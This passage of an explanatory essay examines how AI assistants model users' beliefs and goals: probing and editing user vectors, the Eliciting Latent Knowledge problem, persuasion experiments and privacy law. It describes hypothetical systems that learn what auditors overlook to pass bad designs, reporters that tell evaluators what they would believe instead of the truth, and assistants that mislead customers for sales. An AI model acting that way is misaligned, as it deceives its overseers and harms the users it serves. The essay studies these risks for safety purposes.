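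To test reading, the researchers trained probes to recover the model's multiple-choice answers from the user vector. To test editing, they tried 86 changes, such as "male" to "female", on 50 cases each. The table compares the results with those for random vectors and for the full activations, which were edited with the standard steering method. F1 is an average over the possible answers, and a perfect score is 1.

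| Model | F1: user vector | F1: full activations | F1: random | Answers flipped: user vector | Answers flipped: ordinary steering | Answers flipped: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The vector keeps nearly everything that a probe could read from activations 32 times as long, and edits work much better on the vector. Part of this improvement comes from learning where to write. When the researchers kept the same vector but replaced B with a random map, the edit worked less well in 85 of 86 cases on Llama.

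However, the edits were imprecise. On Llama, changing one attribute also flipped 37 per cent of the model's answers about the other 12 attributes. An overseer who changed a customer's income from "middle" to "low" would, on average, change four or five other entries too, perhaps including her education or mood. If the assistant then recommended a different train, the overseer couldn't be sure that income was the reason.

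The flips are also changes in the model's answers to the kind of question about the user that was used in training. Holmov and colleagues give examples of effects on ordinary behaviour, such as edits that changed the protagonist of a story or a film recommendation. They also found that a model's inferences about a user's intentions affect how readily it refuses requests.

### Stated and inferred attributes

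Many earlier studies, including some of those above, used conversations with the user's attributes deliberately written in. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such conversations also work on natural ones. They built 15,000 examples by adding sentences such as "I don't have much money" to ordinary requests. On Llama, probes trained on these examples had an F1 of 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the artificial examples.

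Holmov and colleagues conclude that a model may represent an attribute differently when a user states it and when the model infers it from context. The probes may also have learned the wording of the added sentences, as Garg's results would suggest. Either way, an overseer should not expect a probe that scores 99 per cent on staged customers to work on real ones. The dashboard group found that an edit has the same effect as stating an attribute, but it may not have the same effect as an attribute the model infers, because a customer's income may influence the assistant through a different mechanism when she never mentions it.

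Using the model's own answers as the target avoids staged users but has other weaknesses. A multiple-choice question forces the model to pick a political orientation for someone who has asked only about trains, so the question may create a belief that the model would not otherwise have used. The answers also varied with the wording. On average, 22 to 28 per cent of the versions of a question produced something other than the most common answer. Choi and colleagues got poor results from asking the 70B model directly, which suggests that such answers could be a worse target in larger models. Holmov and colleagues also did not compare their vector with a classifier that sees only the words, so its reading scores do not answer Garg's question.

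Most of each user vector is the same for everyone. In all three models, the average vector represents a middle-income European man who is apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though the probes gave high confidence only to "well-intentioned". If the assistant knows almost nothing about a customer, the display will probably show something close to this default. An overseer would need to see how far the customer's entries differ from the average to tell what the assistant has inferred about her.

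### Compared with a built-in module

The main advantage of reading a user model afterwards is that an overseer can ask a decoder about things nobody planned for, such as whether the assistant thinks the customer is travelling for work. An inverse planner considers only the goals on its list. But the decoder is itself a language model, and it could give a plausible answer even when the assistant has formed no view on the matter. Holmov and colleagues' vector is easier to check, but it covers only the attributes they chose. No list of readings can show that the assistant uses nothing else about the customer. A strict bottleneck can guarantee this for information that can't bypass it.

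Labels are uncertain in both approaches, though a designer can build a planner so that the variable called "belief" works like a belief. A label on an undivided network comes from a question or an automated description. In Holmov and colleagues' study, the directions for four attributes with different names (good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational style) were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. A dashboard would show four entries, but an overseer could hardly change one without changing the others.

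Neither approach guarantees that edits will work. Changing an entry in an inverse planner changes everything computed from it and nothing else. No current edit to a language model's activations can do both. But the edits to Llama's user vector had more effect than edits to the belief channel of the campus network, which Doering and colleagues built for the purpose.

Reading a user model out of an existing language model also takes less work than building in a separate module. Holmov and colleagues trained about 0.01 per cent as many parameters as the language model contains, and Choi and colleagues trained their smaller decoder on a single processor. The language model keeps its abilities because nobody retrains it. A built-in module may need labelled beliefs and a new design, and may reduce performance. But someone has to fit and test the read-out again whenever the company changes its model.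 Holmov and colleagues found a partial shortcut. When two models' inferences about a user differed, translating one model's vector into the other's format carried over the first model's inference 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random translation.

These studies used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are well behind today's leading systems. For larger models, outsiders can gather mostly behavioural evidence. *User awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 study from Transluce, varies who the user is and compares how models from several developers respond. According to Holmov and colleagues, the models adapt their behaviour to who they infer the user to be, but rarely mention it. Only someone with access to the activations could check for the inference directly, so an outside overseer would need the developer's cooperation.

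The largest gap concerns goals and beliefs. The woman who missed her family dinner needed an assistant that represented that she wanted to arrive by eight and didn't know about the cancellation. Her age, income and continent would not have helped. Holmov and colleagues' list describes a user's intentions only in broad terms, such as benign or adversarial. Choi and colleagues' definition of an attribute allows for "knowledge of a particular fact", but their reported results concern lasting traits such as gender, country and occupation.

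Their method could in principle extend to the travel case. A researcher could stop the conversation after the customer's request, generate many replies and count how many warn her about the cancellation. But an assistant that gives no warning may assume that she already knows, or that she doesn't mind arriving late, just as the walk past the café had two explanations. The researcher could remove the ambiguity by stating in the prompt that she hasn't seen the notice. The decoder would then learn from prompts that state the customer's beliefs, and it might fail when the assistant has to infer them, as the probes trained on stated attributes did.

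## Dangers of giving a system a good model of people, and the replies

An assistant that represents a customer as unaware of a cancellation can use that information to warn her, or to sell her a ticket she would refuse if she knew. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for caution about advanced AI systems that model people. They use "human model" to mean anything that captures human preferences or thinking, from a predictor of approval to an imitation of someone's reasoning, so their argument also covers separate modules. They want more research on safe systems that work without human models, though they do not consider their case decisive.

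### Designs that look good to an auditor

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from ways of finding that out, such as asking whether they approve. A model trained on people's judgements predicts what they approve of. A system that searches hard for outcomes people approve of will tend to find ones that look better than they are. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody optimises for it.

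One example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first run it on data from a made-up city, then on stranger data, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with supporting arguments and statistics. Whether the city should build one of these designs depends partly on whether the system models people. If it models only transport, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it also models how auditors judge designs, it may have found one that satisfies the auditors better than it would serve passengers.

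A system that learns how its auditors work could make their approval much less reliable, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 60 of every 100 designs are good, and the auditors approve 54 of those. If the system knows nothing about the auditors, perhaps 4 of the 40 bad designs also pass, so 93 per cent of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned that auditors check average journey times but rarely read the late-night timetable, it can produce bad designs with excellent averages. If 32 of the 40 bad designs then pass, only 63 per cent of the approved designs are good, even though the auditors are as careful as before.

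Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independence between the system and its audit. They compare it to an exam, which is a weaker test of a student's knowledge of the subject if the student has prepared by studying past papers. Leaving out human models would not restore full independence. When auditors reject a design and developers adjust the system until they approve one, the process still favours designs that fool auditors. But this selection happens only once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a model of the auditors can test every candidate design against that model.

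A designer with separate modules could let the transit planner use a model of passengers but not a model of auditors, since the planner needs to know how far people will walk to a stop but not what an auditor will overlook. However, auditors are people too, so a module that predicts how passengers misread a timetable will also partly predict how auditors misread one. Auditors could regain some independence by using evidence that doesn't depend on their impression of the design, such as the number of passengers left waiting in a late-night trial.

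### Bugs, threats and simulated people

Implementation mistakes could also do more harm in a system that represents what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a reversed sign in the objective. A puzzle-solving system with this bug would be bad at puzzles, but a system with an accurate record of human preferences would pursue whatever people most wanted to avoid. Such a record also attracts threats, because someone who wants to control the system can threaten to harm what it is built to protect.

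Two further concerns apply mainly to very detailed models. A simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". A system that predicts goal-directed people might also develop parts with goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

A small module reduces most of these risks. There is no reason to worry that a table with entries for "arrive before eight" and "knows about the cancellation" can suffer, and it contains little that a blackmailer could use. An inverse planner simulates someone pursuing each goal on its list, but it uses the results only to calculate probabilities. The concerns apply more to a language model that imitates a particular person at length.

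One reader of a later debate on human models suggested limiting a system's social understanding to that of a five-year-old while leaving its physical abilities unlimited. That limit would still allow some deception, since most five-year-olds pass the Sally–Anne test, which requires keeping track of another person's false belief.

### Reporting what a person would believe

Overseers who don't trust their own view of a design could ask the system whether anything is wrong with it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why the answer might not help. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A predictor predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible series of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the highest-rated series. One series might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing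 a picture of it, and people would rate that video highly. The predictor must have represented the trick in some form, or it could not have predicted the picture.

The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for situations that people understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

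In the travel case, an overseer might ask, "Will this booking get her to dinner on time?" A reporter trained on answers from the company's staff could learn to give the answer a staff member would give if they had seen the booking but not the engineering notice.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about agents that earn the best possible feedback in every situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, all of these agents are simulators of the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided it does not favour some agents over others that perform equally well. The second result leaves open whether training could avoid this by examining how an agent arrives at its answers and penalising simulation.

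Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training favour a reporter that translates what the predictor knows over one that simulates what a human would believe. One idea is to penalise complex reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a translator only needs to know how each human concept appears in the predictor. They reject this as a complete solution, because translation could become more complex than simulation if the predictor is large enough. A ready-made model of people further weakens the penalty. If the system already has a module that predicts what people believe, the reporter can use that module without the added complexity of building its own.

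However, a separate module would also help an overseer catch the simulator. The overseer could change the module's entry for the evaluator's belief from "the diamond is safe" to "the diamond is gone" without changing the predictor. A simulator that used the module would then change its answer about the diamond, while a translator would not. The designer could also disconnect the module from the reporter. Neither step is conclusive, because a reporter could learn its own model of the evaluator from the training answers, which contain evidence about how people reason. It would then pass the editing test while still simulating the evaluator.

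Other tests do not need a module. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases that look the same on video but differ in reality. A simulator would give the same answer for all of them and a translator would not, so training could reward varied answers. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being true.

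Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that wait for the predictor's later calculations. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but a simulator usually has to wait until the predictor has worked out what the video will show. The penalty fails if the thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, because what the viewer will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is. These counterexamples show that a method could fail in the worst case, but not how often trained networks would behave this way.

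Lang and Forré's proposal uses a model of the evaluator for the opposite purpose, to allow for the evaluator's mistakes when learning from their scores. If it worked, a system would gain less by reproducing those mistakes. But the proposal needs an accurate account of what evaluators fail to notice, which is the information Kumar and Garrabrant most want to keep out of the system.

### Explanation and manipulation

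To explain a cancellation well or to deceive the customer about it, the assistant needs to know what she has already heard. *Language Models Model Us*, an essay on what chatbots can infer about people, draws a comparison with a con artist, who has to keep a victim's trust for a long time and can lose it with one unbelievable claim.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a later debate on the subject between Garrabrant and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Garrabrant's main worry is that an overseer who examines the internal workings of a system that models people could not tell whether it was manipulating them. He is less worried that such a system will suddenly start to do so. He thinks that with 20 years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he sees no hope of distinguishing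 manipulation from legitimate work that involves modelling people.

Shah, who is more optimistic about oversight, replies that people who give a system feedback on its reasoning as well as its results inevitably teach it about themselves. Developers who kept all information about people out of a system would have to give up this oversight, which might make the system safer than ignorance of people would. Shah still favours directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

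In the travel case, an honest assistant and a manipulative one would have the same entry, "doesn't know about the cancellation", but would use it differently. An overseer would therefore need to log the entry with the message the assistant sent, and look for cases where the entry was high and the message left out the cancellation. This is a good reason to have the module, because in an undivided system the overseer would see the omission but might not be able to tell whether the assistant had represented her as unaware.

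#### What persuasion experiments say about models of people

Language models can be very persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements across two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted people's views on political issues by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

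That advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information the AI provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. A company that wants to limit this kind of persuasion might achieve more by slowing the assistant down than by removing its customer module.

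Tailoring messages also seems to add little. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in covert persuasion on people who used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For some of the 3,160 participants, the chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers had already surveyed people's views, so the chatbot did not have to infer them, but it lacked opportunities to argue. Even after the researchers added an economics news story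 and suggested topics to the platform, 40 per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

Customers ask a travel assistant which train to take, so it has more opportunities to mislead them during its normal work. The small effect on political views is therefore only weak reassurance here.

None of these experiments tested a separate module, and the main comparisons did not vary how accurately the AI modelled the listener's beliefs. A more direct experiment would give the same system each person's own profile, a stranger's profile or no profile, and compare how well it persuaded people and how often it misled them. Persuasion about policy is also a poor proxy for deception about a fact, where knowing that somebody hasn't heard about a cancellation might matter much more than knowing their opinion of basic income.

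#### Beliefs that a system should not steer

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* treats users' beliefs and preferences as potentially "delicate" states, which a system perhaps should not influence. A system can have an incentive to influence these states even if its reward does not include them. For example, if customers who think the early trains are full buy more expensive tickets, an assistant rewarded for sales gains by encouraging that belief. The paper proposes rewarding only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state.

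If a module had named beliefs, the designer could see which variables to protect. But if the assistant got no credit for any benefit that came from changing a belief, it would also have no reason to warn the woman about her train. The designer would have to treat some changes differently, perhaps by rewarding the assistant for giving her true information that she would want, but not for sales that depend on her being mistaken.

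### Privacy and the right to correct an entry

People reveal more about themselves than they intend. In *Language Models Model Us*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, about 300 words from each of several hundred old dating profiles and asked it about the writers. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Attribute | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50 | 86 |
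| Education | 56 | 79 |
| Ethnicity | 60 | 82 |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53 | 66 |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 67 |

In one comparison, excluding profiles with words that indicated the writer's gender lowered the model's accuracy on gender only from 90 to 88 per cent, so the model was using subtler clues. It guessed sexual orientation badly, and a company that stored those guesses would hold many false statements about its customers. The researchers did not measure inferences about beliefs, personality and credulity, though they think these matter more than demographics.

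The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, but it does not ban models of people's beliefs or goals as such. Under Article 5, a system may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also may not exploit weaknesses that result from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if a similar condition about harm is met. An assistant that exploited poor customers' desperation might break this second rule, but one missed dinner is very unlikely to count as significant harm.

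The Act also bans two kinds of inference about the mind. Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Employers and schools may not use it to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a system that inferred an employee's mood from typed messages would probably fall outside that ban.

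The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to see and correct personal data about themselves and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted. Opinions can count as personal data. In the *Nowak* case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. An entry such as "wants a cheap direct train" in a named customer's profile would probably count too. A company can disclose or correct such an entry far more easily than a pattern spread across a network's activations.

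The customer is the best judge of many entries. She knows whether she saw the notice, and she can say that she wants to arrive by eight. But she should not be able to rewrite the log of what the assistant represented when it made the booking, because an overseer needs that log to investigate a complaint. The company could let her change the current entry, keep the old one in a restricted record for a limited time, and mark which entries came from her and which the assistant inferred. Auditors could have read-only access to both the current and old entries.

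Viégas and Wattenberg's group tested an editable display of this kind, the chatbot dashboard, on 19 people. *Language Models Model Us* reports that the dashboard's accuracy rose from about 55 to 80 per cent as the conversations went on, so users would have seen many wrong guesses early on. The essay adds that people may write differently once they can see what the model infers about them. A customer who corrects an entry will assume that the assistant has stopped using the old one, so the company has to test that it has.

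### Restricting or removing the module

The usual reply to these dangers is that capable systems will model people anyway, so the model should be where overseers can see it. Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of the premise. It is hard to describe the task of designing a transit network without describing the people it serves, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever set them. They suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would learn less about people than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading language models have already been trained on human text.

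But adding a module can make a system's model of people much better. PIP-ToM, which keeps a record of what each person has seen, more than doubled GPT-4o's score on one benchmark. Keeping track of who knows what helps a system both explain things to people and lie to them. The reply is therefore stronger for a module that exposes what a system already represents than for one that gives it a new ability.

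Another part of the reply is that overseers can restrict, log or remove a separate model of people. These controls work only if the system has no other way to get the same information. For example, when Doering and colleagues retrained their campus network without its belief channel, it no longer produced readable beliefs but still predicted destinations almost as well as before.

Removing information is even harder when the assistant can read a customer's messages. If 300 words are enough to infer her education, deleting the entry for education achieves little. To confirm a deletion, an overseer would have to look for the same information elsewhere, for example by training a probe on the rest of the network. But a probe can miss information stored in an unfamiliar form, so a better check might be to compare how the assistant treats customers who differ only in the deleted attribute.

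The company could close off more routes by splitting the work between components. One component would read the customer's messages and fill in a short form with her destination, preferred times and maximum fare. The booking component would see only the form and whatever the customer module passed to it. Removing the module would then leave the booking component with only the form and any other information about her that leaked through it. It would also remove the entry showing that she hadn't heard about the cancellation, so the assistant might book the ten o'clock arrival again.
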